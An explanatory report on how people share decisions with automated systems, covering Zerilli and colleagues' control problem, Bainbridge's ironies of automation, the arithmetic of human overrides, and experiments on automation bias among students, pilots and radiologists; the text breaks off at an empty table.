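# How people share parts of a decision with systems that are better or worse than they are

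## What does it mean to share part of a decision with a system?

A decision-support system is software that recommends, predicts or decides part of what a person has to decide. Doctors use such systems in diagnosis, judges use them to estimate whether a prisoner will reoffend, and border agencies use them to compare faces with passports. A border officer's decision to admit a traveller depends on several smaller judgments: whether the passport photo shows the person carrying it, whether the luggage contains anything that customs rules forbid, and whether the traveller's account of the visit is believable. Each of these is a sub-decision, and an agency can give one to software and leave the others to its staff. At SmartGate, an automated passport gate, a machine checks passports while customs officers and sniffer dogs deal with the rest.

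Whether sharing the decision is a good idea depends partly on how well an officer would match faces unaided, and people match faces rather badly. In *Passport Officers' Errors in Face Matching*, White, Kemp and colleagues (2014) asked passport-issuing officers to compare photos with live card-bearers. The officers accepted 14% of the "fraudulent" photos, and in a further test they did no better than students. Some officers were very accurate, but length of experience did not explain which ones. In *Human–Computer Interaction in Face Matching*, Fysh and Bindemann (2018) cite error rates of up to 20% even for high-quality photos taken under uniform lighting.

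Here, a system is superior if it is more accurate on a given sub-decision than the person working alone, and inferior if it is less accurate. A superior system can still be wrong fairly often.

### The argument from d0 to d3

John Zerilli and colleagues (2019), in *Algorithmic Decision-Making and the Control Problem*, consider a decision D made up of four sub-decisions, d0, d1, d2 and d3, with software available for d3. For a border officer, d3 might be the passport match. If the software is better than the officer at d3, the officer can concentrate entirely on d0, d1 and d2 and essentially ignore d3. If the software is worse, the officer still has to make all four sub-decisions and must also weigh the software's answer at d3.

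An allocation is complementary when the person and the system decide different sub-decisions, or different cases, and neither checks the other. Zerilli and colleagues argue that the person should then be effectively barred from interfering with the system's outputs, and perhaps from even seeing them, because human adjustments tend to introduce errors. A sub-decision is shared when the person and the system both work on it and the person answers for the result. Zerilli and colleagues call this supplementary coupling, and compare the system to an expert witness who helps a judge work out a sentence.

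Almost by definition, a superior system relieves the officer of a task and an inferior one does not. How people actually behave when they work with either kind is open to dispute.

### Three options and a dangerous case

The worry behind the argument is what Zerilli and colleagues call the control problem: people who work with a reliable system tend to become complacent, rely on it too much, or lose confidence in their own judgment. (Reliability is the share of cases in which the system's output is correct.) They doubt that anything removes this tendency once a system works well most of the time and the person's only job is to watch it. For high-stakes decisions they therefore look for ways around it, and they find three. An organisation can (a) use a system so plainly suboptimal that nobody is tempted to trust it, (b) break the decision into parts and automate only some of them, or (c) wait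 until a system reaches near-perfect, better-than-human reliability. The options combine, and the combinations matter more than the bare list:

| Arrangement | Who decides | Example given by Zerilli and colleagues | Their verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plainly suboptimal system, whole decision (a) | Person and system share the decision | Medical diagnostic tools | Proceed with caution |
| Decision split, better-than-human system on some parts (b + c) | Each decides its own parts | New Zealand's accident-claims system | Recommended |
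| Decision split, plainly suboptimal system on some part (a + b) | Person and system share that part | Tools that predict reoffending | Proceed with caution |
| Mostly reliable system with a person in the loop | System acts, person monitors | Cars with Level 2 automation | "Danger! Control problem!" |
| Better-than-human system, whole decision (c) | System alone | Fully self-driving cars, eventually; software that predicts court rulings | Recommended |

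The New Zealand system accepts simple injury claims by itself and refers the rest to staff. The driver of a Level 2 car can take their hands and feet off the controls but must keep watching the road. This role is called monitoring, which means watching a system's outputs to catch and correct its errors.

As a system becomes more reliable, it makes fewer errors, but people also look for them less. This is why the dangerous arrangement contains a better system than the ones marked "caution". A mostly reliable system still makes errors after people have largely stopped watching for them, whereas somebody is still watching a poor one. Past some very high threshold people are still complacent, but it no longer matters because so few errors remain. Improving a tool can therefore make the arrangement around it worse. Zerilli and colleagues expect this of tools that predict reoffending, where a tired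 judge may start to go along with the score just as the tool loses its more obvious faults.

Splitting the decision does not help if the automated part is only mostly reliable. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (Parasuraman and Manzey, 2010) reviews experiments in which operators became complacent when manual tasks competed with the automated one for their attention. These results suggest that an officer who is busy with luggage and interviews would be less alert to problems at the passport gate than a colleague who only watches screens.

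One weakness of the scheme is that Zerilli and colleagues use "near-perfect" and "better-than-human" as if they were one standard, when for face matching they are far apart. A hypothetical gate that wrongly accepted 5% of impostors would beat the officers whom White and colleagues tested by a wide margin, but nobody would call it near-perfect. It is unclear whether the agency should leave such a gate alone because it is better than the officers, or place it in the dangerous row because its errors are common enough to matter and rare enough to make people complacent. Elsewhere, Zerilli and colleagues ask for considerably fewer errors than a proficient human expert makes. That test is clearer, but it still doesn't settle what the agency should do with the gate.

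Automated face recognition at borders mostly runs under human operators who can intervene and override it, replacing the system's answer with another, according to *Use-inspired basic research on individual differences in face identification*. How much this protects anyone depends on how accurate the operators are. For *Error Rates in Users of Automatic Face Recognition Software* (2015), White's group gave people lists of candidate faces from commercial software of the kind that passport offices use. Participants erred on about one list in two, and trained officers who check some 60 such lists a day did no better than untrained students. Since the person makes the final identification, the whole procedure cannot be much more accurate than that person. Searching a list of faces is harder than comparing one traveller with one photo, so this error rate does not apply directly to border gates.

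### Why monitoring is hard

The case against using people as monitors is much older than machine learning. Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, made it about process plants and aircraft cockpits in *Ironies of Automation* (1983). She observed that designers automate what they can and leave the operator with the tasks they could not work out how to automate, plus the duty to watch the machinery and take over when it fails. This led to her main irony, that the more advanced the control system is, the more may depend on the human operator. Hollnagel and Dekker (2024), in *The ironies of 'human factors'*, interpret an irony in her sense as a solution that increases a problem instead of reducing it.

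Zerilli and colleagues sort her points into four difficulties.

A company installs a computer because it decides faster than people do and takes more dimensions into account, but this also means that people lack the capacity to check in real time whether it is following its rules correctly. The operator can only judge, at a more general level, whether its decisions look acceptable. If the company automated because human judgment was inadequate, it is unclear why that judgment should prevail when the two disagree. Bainbridge called this kind of monitoring an impossible task. A newer example is high-frequency trading, where many more trades may go through while a person is still diagnosing a fault.

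Vigilance experiments from around 1950 showed that after about half an hour, even a highly motivated person cannot keep effective visual attention on a source where very little happens. Industrial plants therefore use alarms, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm system breaks. Requiring operators to keep a log does not solve this, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

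The problem of attitude is that operators stop monitoring a system effectively after it has run acceptably for a long time. Bainbridge remarked on this only briefly, but most later research in the field concentrated on it, as do Zerilli and colleagues.

Skills fade when people do not use them. A formerly experienced operator who has only been watching a process may set it oscillating when he takes the controls. Operators also usually take over because something unusual has gone wrong. Manual operators might come into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the state of the plant, but an emergency leaves no time for that. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need anyone to step in, may need the greatest investment in operator training.

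I expect the half-hour limit to matter less for a judge or a border officer, given the nature of their work, because a new case arrives every few minutes and each needs some response. Capacity and attitude seem more likely to apply to them.

Zerilli and colleagues see no reason to think that machine learning causes less complacency than older automation did. This is a fair presumption, but it needs evidence from offices and courts as well as cockpits.

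Complementary allocation gives person and machine the tasks each does best. Bainbridge thought this was insufficient, because a list of strengths leaves out how the two work together and how the person keeps their skill and motivation. Taking away the easy parts of a job can make the difficult parts harder. A border officer who no longer handles passports may lose something that helped in judging travellers' stories.

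### Why use an inferior tool at all?

A plainly inferior tool may avoid the control problem, but that alone is no reason to use one. Bainbridge mentions a 1980 study by Ephrath in which computer aiding made overall performance worse because the operators still made the decisions themselves, and checking the computer added to their workload. A tool is worth this extra work only if it contributes something the person lacks.

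Zerilli and colleagues think a system that is less accurate than a person can still improve that person's decisions, if it draws on information the person does not have or uses a method that people cannot carry out. Software that predicts reoffending, for example, extracts patterns from very large databases, which no judge could do unaided, and it does not tire over the course of a day. Suppose a judge is right in 75% of cases and the tool in 70%. The tool is useless to the judge if it is wrong in every case the judge gets wrong. But if it gets some of those cases right, a judge who could tell when to follow it would be right more than 75% of the time.

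*A Taxonomy of Human and ML Strengths in Decision-Making* (2022) simulated a human and a machine that each learned by linear regression from partly different features. The more features they shared, the less they complemented each other within single cases. Both were equations, so the result concerns information and doesn't account for how people behave.

*A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) also accounts for people misusing an AI's output. In its model, an AI must pass one capability threshold before it helps the person and another before it is better to bypass the person. When the person's and the AI's information overlaps little, the pair outperforms either alone at every capability below the second threshold. With more overlap, a weak AI leaves the person worse off than no AI, because the harm from misusing its output exceeds the small benefit it adds. The two thresholds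 also move closer together as overlap grows, which narrows the range of AI capability in which working together is worthwhile.

An inferior tool must therefore be poor enough that nobody trusts it blindly, but informative enough to be worth consulting. Its users must also be able to see that it is poor, and often they cannot. Zerilli and colleagues cite a system in Washington, D.C., that people had long assumed was rigorously validated. It stayed in use for 14 years on that assumption, until a court challenge succeeded. Their argument that people stay alert when using an inferior tool applies only when the tool is plainly inferior.

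### Names for the errors and the gains

Automation bias means giving a system's output more weight than other evidence warrants. It leads to two kinds of error:

- An error of commission is following a wrong output. The gate reports a match, the face in front of the officer is visibly different, and the officer admits the traveller.
- An error of omission is missing what the system missed. The document scanner does not flag a forged page, and the officer does not look for one.

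Complacency is checking a system too little because it is usually right, as when an officer stops glancing at faces after weeks of correct matches. It overlaps a good deal with automation bias in practice, and Parasuraman and Manzey attribute both to people trusting the automation too much.

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, distinguish two kinds of gain: augmentation, when a person and a system together do better than the person alone, and synergy, when they do better than either does alone. If an officer gets 80% of matches right, the software 95% and the two together 90%, there is augmentation but no synergy, and the agency would have done better to use the software by itself. If the two together got 97% right, there would be synergy.

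The gap between the two is large in the published experiments. *AutoAnalysis* (2026), a self-updating successor to that review, pools 1,955 comparisons of human-AI pairs with people working alone and finds an average gain of 0.53 standard deviations. In the 171 comparisons that also measured the AI alone, pairs did worse than the better partner alone by an average of 0.35 standard deviations. Results vary widely from task to task, so neither average predicts the result at a particular border or clinic.

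Researchers use "complementarity" in two senses. *Epistemology gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (2026) points out that some use it for what Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone call synergy, which they establish by measuring results afterwards. Zerilli and colleagues use "complementary allocation" to mean a way of dividing work. An agency can divide the border check exactly as they recommend and still not know whether the outcome is better than what its officers or its software would have achieved alone.

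Zerilli and colleagues' argument depends on two empirical claims. The first is that people can leave a superior system alone. This is wrong if checking such a system catches enough errors to justify the effort, or if a system that is better on average is worse on some group of cases that people could recognise. The second is that a plainly inferior system keeps people alert. They base this on studies in which operators detected more failures when the automation was less reliable. It is wrong if doctors, judges and officers keep following poor advice after they have seen it go wrong.

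## When does a human check add accuracy, and when does it reduce it?

An officer who checks a passport gate's decisions will correct some of its errors but also overrule some of its right answers. Zerilli and colleagues advise people to leave a superior system alone because human adjustments tend to introduce errors. Adjustments can also remove errors, though, and simple algebra shows how good a checker has to be to improve accuracy overall.

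### Corrections and spoiled answers

Let *a* be the system's accuracy, *c* the share of its errors that the person corrects, and *f* the share of its right answers that the person spoils. A right answer survives unless the person spoils it, and a wrong one becomes right only if the person corrects it, so the accuracy of the checked system is:

a(1 − f) + (1 − a)c

This exceeds *a* only if (1 − a)c is larger than af, or in other words if:

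c/f > a/(1 − a)

The formula and the examples worked from it are the report's own arithmetic, not a published finding.

An officer with the same habits can make a poor gate more accurate and a good one less accurate. Suppose a gate gets 90% of 1,000 matches right, and an officer corrects half of its 100 errors, gaining 50 cases. If she also wrongly overturns 5% of the 900 right answers, she loses 45 cases, and accuracy rises to 90.5%. If she overturns 10%, she loses 90, and accuracy falls 4 points to 86%. At a gate that is right only 60% of the time, an officer who corrects half the errors and overturns 10% of the right answers gains 200 cases and loses 60, which raises accuracy 14 points to 74%.

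| System's accuracy | c/f must exceed | Most right answers the person can spoil, if they correct half the errors |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 1.5 | 33% |
| 80% | 4 | 12.5% |
| 90% | 9 | 5.6% |
| 95% | 19 | 2.6% |
| 99% | 99 | 0.5% |

When there are only two possible answers, a human check adds accuracy only if more than half of the person's overrides are right. An agency could count how many were right if it eventually learns the truth about each case. Courts often can't, because a judge who keeps someone in prison never finds out whether that person would have reoffended if released.

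A person who always imposes their own answer does no better than they would alone. If that person is right with probability *h*, and their mistakes are independent of the system's, then c is h and f is 1 − h, so the check helps only if h is greater than a. Settling each disagreement by tossing a coin halves both c and f and leaves their ratio unchanged. The general answer to Bainbridge's question of whose judgment should prevail is therefore whoever's is more accurate. A person who is less accurate than the system can improve it only by overriding it where their evidence is unusually good and accepting its answer otherwise.

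Complacency can also raise accuracy. Suppose the officer who corrects half the errors of the 90% gate and overturns a tenth of its right answers becomes complacent, and both rates halve. Accuracy rises from 86% to 88%, because the right answers she no longer overturns outnumber the errors she no longer corrects. When both rates fall in proportion, complacency reduces accuracy only where an attentive check would have raised it. But the rates may not fall equally, and an officer who has stopped looking at faces may stop correcting errors before she stops overturning right answers.

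In-Mind's *Why putting humans in the loop can make decision-making with AI worse* suggests that one reason people spoil right answers is that the person who is legally and ethically responsible feels a need to contribute something. People also underestimate the system's accuracy, even after seeing the statistics, and reject a machine's advice when they would accept the same advice from a colleague. These tendencies have little to do with whether the system is wrong in a given case, so they will probably raise f more than c.

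### The most that two judges can achieve

Accuracy is an awkward measure for comparing judges, because it depends on how common each kind of case is and on how cautious the judge is. If impostors are rare, a passport officer who accepts everyone is almost always right. Signal detection theory separates caution from the ability to tell two kinds of case apart, and measures that ability by d' ("d prime"). This is the share of impostors the officer flags minus the share of genuine travellers she wrongly flags, with both shares first converted into standard deviations on a normal curve. A d' of 0 is no better than guessing, and a d' of 5 is nearly perfect. An officer who flags 84% of impostors and 16% of genuine travellers has a d' of about 2.

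*Systems with Human Monitors* (Sorkin and Woods, 1985) applied this theory to flight decks and control rooms where an automated monitor alerts a human one. If two judges have independent evidence, the best possible combination of their judgments has a d' equal to the square root of the sum of their squared d' values. *Benchmarking Aided Decision Making in a Signal Detection Task* (Bartlett and McCarley, 2017) takes this benchmark from later work by Sorkin. By this formula, an officer with a d' of 1.5 and a gate with a d' of 2.0 could reach 2.5 together. If half the travellers were impostors and neither judge favoured either answer, the officer would be about 77% accurate, the gate about 84% and the two together about 89%.

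To reach this ceiling, somebody has to weight each judge's evidence in proportion to that judge's d', and the judges must not share their mistakes. An officer and a gate look at the same face and the same photo, and a bad photo misleads both. If the errors in their evidence correlate at *r*, the square of the best combined d' becomes:

(d₁² + d₂² − 2r·d₁·d₂) / (1 − r²)

At a correlation of 0.5, the same officer and gate together reach a d' of only about 2.08, or 85% accuracy. At 0.75 they reach 2.0, the same as the gate alone. The gain disappears when the correlation equals the ratio of the weaker d' to the stronger one, here 1.5 to 2.0, so a much weaker partner must be much more independent to add accuracy.

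The theory also gives a rule for single cases. *Calculating Optimal d' for Aided Conditions* says that, with equal payoffs, the ideal judge should require evidence in proportion to the odds against what they are looking for. If one in ten of a gate's answers is wrong, the officer should override an answer only when what she sees is at least nine times as likely if the answer is wrong as if it is right. The table shows the same figure of nine for a 90% system. For an 80% system, the figure is four.

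People do adjust in this direction, but by less than the ideal amount. Bartlett and McCarley cite several studies in which operators changed their standard of evidence too little after hearing from an automated aid. In *Leaving money on the table* (2025), an experiment with 127 participants, performance fell furthest short of the ideal when the aid was most reliable and when the task was hardest. These findings are not a full account of how teams of people and machines perform, but they clearly show that a team can't be assumed to reach the best performance possible.

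### How different do the two have to be?

Researchers can estimate how strongly two judges' errors correlate. In *Bayesian modeling of human–AI complementarity*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2022) had 145 people sort distorted photographs into 16 categories, such as bear, oven and boat, and say how confident they were. Five neural networks classified the same 4,800 images. A statistical model then combined the answers from two people, two networks, or one of each. The evidence from a person and a network correlated at about 0.4, compared with about 0.7 for two people and 0.65 to 0.75 for two networks. Some images were hard for every participant but for hardly any network, and for others the reverse was true.

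Steyvers and colleagues define complementarity as a mixed pair beating both a pair of people and a pair of machines. In their model this is harder to achieve than synergy, because adding a second machine also improves on one machine alone. The exact condition they derived depends on the gap in ability between the person and the machine and on the three correlations. With correlations of 0.33 for mixed pairs, 0.62 for people and 0.71 for machines, their formula gives a fairly narrow range: the machine's ability to tell the categories apart must be between roughly 0.8 and 1.4 times the person's. If the correlation for mixed pairs were zero, the range would widen to between about 0.5 and 2.4 times.

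Within that band, it doesn't matter which of the two is better. A person can gain more from working with a somewhat worse machine than with a second person, and a machine can likewise gain more from a somewhat worse person than from a second machine. This supports Zerilli and colleagues' claim that an inferior tool can be useful. It also counts against them, because a system's superiority is not by itself a reason to remove the person from the decision.

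But the participants in this experiment didn't check the networks' answers, or even see them. A statistical model trained on images with known labels combined the two sets of answers. On the most distorted images, the model was right 63.6% of the time when it used only the answers, and 74.8% when it also used each side's confidence and corrected for each side's habitual mistakes. An agency could do the same by collecting the officer's judgment and the gate's result separately and combining them by formula, though the officer would no longer have the final say.

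The theoretical result also assumes that somebody knows the abilities and correlations involved. *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty* (2026) points this out and treats uncertainty about them as one reason complementarity may be so hard to achieve in practice. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* makes a similar assumption when it shows that seeing an AI's output can never make a person do worse, though more expert people gain less from it. The person must use the output perfectly, allowing for whatever it duplicates of their own information, which an officer in her third week with a new gate has no way of doing.

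### No free lunch

In *A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration*, Peng, Garg and Kleinberg (2024) prove that there is very little two judges can safely do to combine their judgments if each knows how sure to be but nobody knows how their mistakes are related.

In their setting, each judge gives a probability that the answer to a yes-or-no question is yes. The judges are calibrated, meaning that the answer is yes in 90% of the cases to which a judge gives 90%. A collaboration rule turns the judges' probabilities into a yes or a no, for example by averaging them, taking a majority vote or following the most confident judge. Peng and colleagues set a modest requirement, that the rule never do worse than the *least* accurate judge, whatever the cases are like. They show that any rule that meets it must always follow the same judge, except where another judge is completely certain.

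A made-up example in the spirit of their proof shows how things go wrong. An officer and a gate each estimate the probability that a traveller matches the passport photo, for 64 travellers:

| Officer's estimate | Gate's estimate | Number of travellers | Who they are |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 90% | 3 | Impostors |
| 90% | 40% | 3 | Impostors |
| 40% | 100% | 2 | Genuine |
| 100% | 40% | 2 | Genuine |
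| 100% | 90% | 27 | Genuine |
| 90% | 100% | 27 | Genuine |

The officer and the gate are both perfectly calibrated. The officer gives five travellers a 40% chance of being genuine, and two of them are. She gives another thirty a 90% chance, and 27 of them are. Working alone, she makes five errors, admitting three impostors and turning away two genuine travellers. The gate alone also makes five. If they average their estimates, they admit all six impostors and make six errors. Following whichever is more confident gives the same result. But anyone who had kept a record of both estimates would see that, although each judge's 90% estimates are right on average, a 90% paired with a 40% always means an impostor. Using that record, they would make no errors.

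The theorem shows that any fixed rule does worse than both judges in some cases, not that averaging usually fails. It applies to yes-or-no questions where every error counts equally and the rule involves no randomness. If the judges instead report a probability and are penalized by the square of its distance from the truth, averaging can never do worse than the worse judge. Peng and colleagues leave open what happens with more than two possible answers, and which restrictions on the cases would make collaboration safe.

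They find that methods with a guarantee tend to have two things that the setting they study lacks. The first is independent errors, which are why a large jury can be more accurate than any of its members. The second is knowledge, learned from past cases, of how the judges' answers relate to one another. Nobody can ensure that a person and a machine err independently, so in practice an organisation has to rely on learning, either by training software on joint records or by letting people find out how their cases ended.

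Research on human-AI teams has mostly left out this kind of learning. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human—AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2026) re-examined the 74 studies reviewed by Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone and found that only ten had any condition in which participants learned the right answers. A typical study gave people 30 cases in a single session with no practice. Synergy looked somewhat better in studies with feedback, but the evidence is tentative, and no study had deliberately varied feedback. Participants who never learn when the AI is wrong are in much the same position as the judges in the theorem and are unlikely to override it well.

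### The broken leg

The exception for certainty is useful in cases like one the psychologist Paul Meehl described in the 1950s. A formula predicts from a professor's habits that he will very probably go to the cinema tonight. Somebody who knows that he has just broken his leg should ignore the formula, even if it predicts cinema visits far better than they do. The formula doesn't account for broken legs, and with a fresh fracture he almost certainly won't go.

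If the formula gives a 90% chance that someone will go to the cinema, a new fact should change the prediction to staying at home only if it is more than nine times as common among people who stay at home as among people who go. A broken leg easily meets this standard, but a tired expression does not. Similarly, a border officer who sees the edge of a silicone mask at a traveller's neck has strong enough evidence to overrule the automated gate. An impression that the nose looks wrong is not enough, because the gate has already compared the noses and is better at it.

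The officer may be very sure of her feeling about the nose, but Peng and colleagues explain why that isn't enough. A judge who is right in 95% of the cases where they feel 95% sure may be right much less often in the subset where a good system disagrees. Only complete certainty avoids this problem, and only for a judge who is never wrong when certain. Real people are sometimes wrong even when they feel certain, so the safety of the broken-leg rule depends on how easy it is to verify the facts that trigger it.

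People who are allowed to override a system can also easily do so too often. Suppose one case in a thousand contains a broken leg, and the system gets all of those cases wrong. Catching them all adds 0.1 percentage points to accuracy. If the system is right in 90% of ordinary cases, and people also override it in 1% of them, choosing which ones no better than at random, they lose 0.8 points, eight times what they gained.

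Zerilli and colleagues' proposed ban on interference seems right for comparing faces, unless the officers' overrides turn out to be good. But an officer can report a mask without knowing what the gate decided. An agency could therefore forbid staff to second-guess the match and still require them to act on a short list of facts the gate cannot detect.

### Better than human is not near perfect

Zerilli and colleagues run these two standards together, but they come apart in both directions.

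In one study of lung cancer that In-Mind describes, an AI system was right in 80% of cases and experienced radiologists in around 60%. The system's remaining errors are worth catching, but the radiologists may not be able to catch them. If the cases were evenly split between two diagnoses and the radiologists' errors were independent of the system's, the ideal combination of both would be right about 81% of the time. Any correlation between their errors would shrink this gain, and a radiologist who overrode the system slightly too often would eliminate it. Information that the system lacks, such as an earlier scan from another hospital, could still help these patients. *Three Challenges for AI-Assisted Decision-Making* raises the question of why, ethics and law aside, a person should take part at all when they could do better by always following the AI. There may be no good reason to involve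 a person who is only giving a general second opinion on the same scan.

A system can also be extremely accurate and still deserve a check. So far every error has counted the same, but admitting an impostor is usually worse than stopping an innocent traveller for a moment. When costs differ, the condition for a worthwhile check becomes:

c/f > a/(1 − a) × (cost of spoiling a right answer / cost of leaving an error)

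Suppose 100 of 100,000 travellers are impostors, and a gate admits every genuine traveller and 5 of the impostors. Its decisions to admit are right 99.995% of the time. Officers then check everyone it admitted. They miss 14% of impostors, like the passport officers White and colleagues tested, and we assume they wrongly stop 5% of genuine travellers. They would catch about 4 of the 5 impostors but stop nearly 5,000 genuine travellers, reducing accuracy to about 95%. The check is worthwhile only if admitting an impostor is more than about 1,160 times as bad as stopping a genuine traveller. That ratio may be reasonable if stopping someone means two minutes of questions, but it is harder to justify if it means refusing entry. The officers would probably catch fewer impostors than this, because someone who resembles the photo closely enough to fool the gate will probably fool some of them too.

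## How well do people monitor a tool that is usually right?

Whether an officer's check is worthwhile depends a good deal on the share of the gate's errors she catches. Psychologists have measured this share for other tools since the early 1990s, first in flight simulations and later with doctors. They usually give people an automated aid, make it fail at chosen moments, and count how often people notice.

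### Steady and changing reliability

Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, had 40 people fly a simulation on a PC for four 30-minute sessions. They steered and managed the fuel by hand while an automated routine monitored the gauges for malfunctions. The routine detected a constant share of malfunctions for some participants and alternated between a low and a high share every ten minutes for others. After about 20 minutes, people with the constant routine were much worse at noticing the malfunctions it missed than people with the alternating one.

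*Adaptive Automation and Human Performance* (Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues, 1992) gives more detail on what appears to be the first of these experiments. The experiment had 24 participants, four gauges, and 16 malfunctions in every ten-minute block. The routine normally corrected a malfunction within four seconds. If it missed one, the participant had ten seconds to press a key. The steady routine caught 14 of the 16 malfunctions (87.5%) for half of its users and 9 of the 16 (56%) for the other half. The changing routine switched between these two rates.

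After four blocks, people with the changing routine were catching more than 80% of the malfunctions it missed, while people with the steady routine continued to miss many. The group with the changing routine did not respond more slowly or fly worse. When the researchers switched the routine off for the last 20 minutes, people who had used the steady routine improved but still caught fewer malfunctions than the others. Parasuraman and colleagues suggest that when a device always behaves the same way, people form an opinion of it early and stop revising that opinion.

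But when watching the gauges was their only task, people detected failures very efficiently, whether or not the routine's reliability changed.

People whose steady routine missed 44% of malfunctions were no better at catching them than people whose steady routine missed 12.5%. This surprised the researchers, and it counts against the expectation of Zerilli and colleagues that people watch a poor system more closely. But the experiment split 24 people into four groups, so it could easily have failed to detect a moderate difference.

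### With an aid and without one

These experiments compare different kinds of automation and don't show how well people would have done with none. Linda Skitka, a psychologist at the University of Illinois at Chicago, compared people working with and without automation in an experiment with Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick, published in 1999 as *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?*. Skitka's report to NASA, *Automation*, gives a full account of what appears to be the same experiment.

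Eighty students used a joystick to keep a symbol on a moving target. They also had to press buttons when a gauge entered its red zone or when their aircraft passed a marker on a map. Half of them had an aid that announced these events and recommended a response. Out of 100 events, the aid failed to announce six and gave a wrong instruction on another six. The students knew that the aid was imperfect and that the gauges and map were always right.

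| Average per student | With the aid | Without the aid |
|---|---|---|
| Events missed, of the 6 the aid did not announce | 2.44 | 0.18 |
| Wrong instructions followed, of 6 | 3.92 | None given |
| Correct responses to the other 88 events | 83.0 | 71.9 |
| Correct responses to all 100 events | 88.7 | 83.7 |

Students with the aid missed 41% of the events it failed to announce, compared with 3% for students without it. (Skitka's discussion implies 35% for the first group, but her totals give 41%.) Students with the aid also followed about two thirds of its wrong instructions, and nearly a quarter of them followed all six.

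Students with the aid did better overall, because it helped them on the 88 events it got right. The aid was better than the students were on their own, since anyone who simply obeyed it would have scored 88, while students working alone scored 83.7. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) still treated the experiment as a reason for alarm about modern cockpits.

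The students' checking improved on the aid's own score by less than one event in a hundred. They corrected about 47% of the aid's errors but changed about 6% of its right answers to wrong ones. With an aid that is 88% accurate, checking helps only if the first rate is at least 7.3 times the second, and for these students it was about 8.3 times. If they had noticed the unannounced events as often as the students without an aid did, they would have scored about 91%.

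On average, the students estimated that the aid announced 81% of events, when it actually announced 94%, so overestimating the aid does not seem to explain their errors. Students who felt that the aid let them offload responsibility for the gauges and the map made more errors of both kinds, which suggests that people can leave work to a tool even when they have a fairly low opinion of it.

### Professional pilots

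Students with a joystick have little at stake and little practice. *Automation Bias*, a 1998 paper by Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, reports a study of professional pilots who were used to "glass cockpits", where computer screens replace most of the dials. The pilots made errors of both omission and commission in simulated flights that gave them opportunities for each.

In *Searching for coherence in a correspondence world*, Mosier (2009) recalls that pilots in this study and a later one justified shutting down an engine after a fire warning by saying that several other indicators had confirmed the fire, when none of those indicators had been present. Mosier calls this a phantom memory and suggests that experience can make it worse, because experienced pilots know what a real fire looks like on the instruments and see what they expect to see.

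Shutting down the engine isn't in itself good evidence of bias, because most airliners can fly with one engine off and ignoring a real fire could be far worse than obeying a false alarm. The false memories are better evidence, since they show that pilots believed they had checked the warning when they had not. If an airline asked its crews whether they verify such warnings, they would therefore say they do, even if they don't.

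### Not looking, and looking without believing

Parasuraman and Manzey's review describes two ways a person can miss a system's error. The person may be attending to another task and never see the evidence against the system, or may see that evidence but give it too little weight because it conflicts with the system's output.

These failures need different remedies. Giving a border officer fewer other duties may help if she isn't looking at travellers' faces, but it will do little if she looks and then defers to the gate. A missed error usually looks the same in either case. Skitka recorded which buttons the students pressed, so we can't tell from her results whether a student who followed a wrong instruction had looked at the gauge.

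The evidence is mixed on whether people who stop monitoring a tool to concentrate on other tasks do those tasks better. Skitka's aid did not significantly improve how well students tracked the target, and they found the work no easier with it. In a separate experiment in the 1992 report, automating one task did improve people's performance on another, though the benefit shrank with practice. Participants also had to note irregularities in the automated task. They reported 50% of them when that task was tracking, 40% when it was watching gauges and 25% when it was managing fuel. The researchers avoided asking about irregularities after every block so that people would not go looking for them.

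Later simulations of process control add a third possibility, that people look directly at a contradictory reading without taking it in. The pilots' phantom memories fit this well, as does a crash Mosier describes, in which an Airbus A320 hit a mountain near Strasbourg in 1992. Investigators believe the crew meant to descend at an angle of 3.3 degrees but had left the autopilot in a mode where the same digits meant 3,300 feet per minute. The autopilot carried out the setting correctly, and the display looked much as it would have on a normal approach.

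Pilots who do notice a conflict tend to respond sensibly. In another experiment that Mosier reports, pilots with contradictory information took longer to make a diagnosis, checked more of the information, and double-checked more often. Under time pressure, they searched less thoroughly and their diagnoses were less accurate.

### Doctors

In breast cancer screening, as in gauge-watching, the important cases are rare and easy to miss. Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues (2004), in *Effects of Incorrect Computer-Aided Detection (CAD) Output on Human Decision-Making in Mammography*, studied software that marks suspicious areas on a mammogram. Twenty film readers judged 60 cases with the software's marks, and 19 other readers judged the same cases without them. Thirty of the cases were cancers, chosen so that the software was wrong about half of them.

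Readers with the software detected fewer of the cancers than readers without it, and the difference was largest for cancers the software had failed to mark correctly. Alberdi and colleagues ran the second group to follow up an unexpected result in the first, so differences between the two sets of readers may explain part of the gap.

Software that marks an area leaves the judgment to the reader, whereas some newer tools supply the judgment itself. For *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale of how suspicious an image looks. What the radiologists took to be an AI system suggested a rating for each one. After ten practice cases with correct suggestions, they rated 40 more, of which 12 came with a wrong suggestion:

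| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 80% | 20% |
| Moderately experienced | 81% | 25% |
| Very experienced | 82% | 46% |

These differences are very large, but they don't measure how much harm the suggestions did. Measuring that would require a comparison with radiologists who rated the same images without suggestions, since they too would have got some wrong.

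Language models give doctors a diagnosis and an argument for it. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial with 44 doctors in Pakistan. Each doctor worked through six written cases with advice from ChatGPT. One group received the advice unaltered, and the other received advice with errors that the researchers had inserted in three cases. The first group scored 85% on average, and the second scored 73%. If the whole difference came from the three altered cases, the errors lowered scores on those cases by about 23 points on average.

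The trial compares good advice with bad advice, so it shows that doctors missed some of the errors. It doesn't show whether they would have done better without the model, which depends on how often the model is wrong in ordinary use.

### How often the systems were wrong

Most of these experiments include far more errors than a working tool would make, because waiting for natural errors would require thousands of cases.

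| Experiment | Participants | How often the system was wrong |
|---|---|---|
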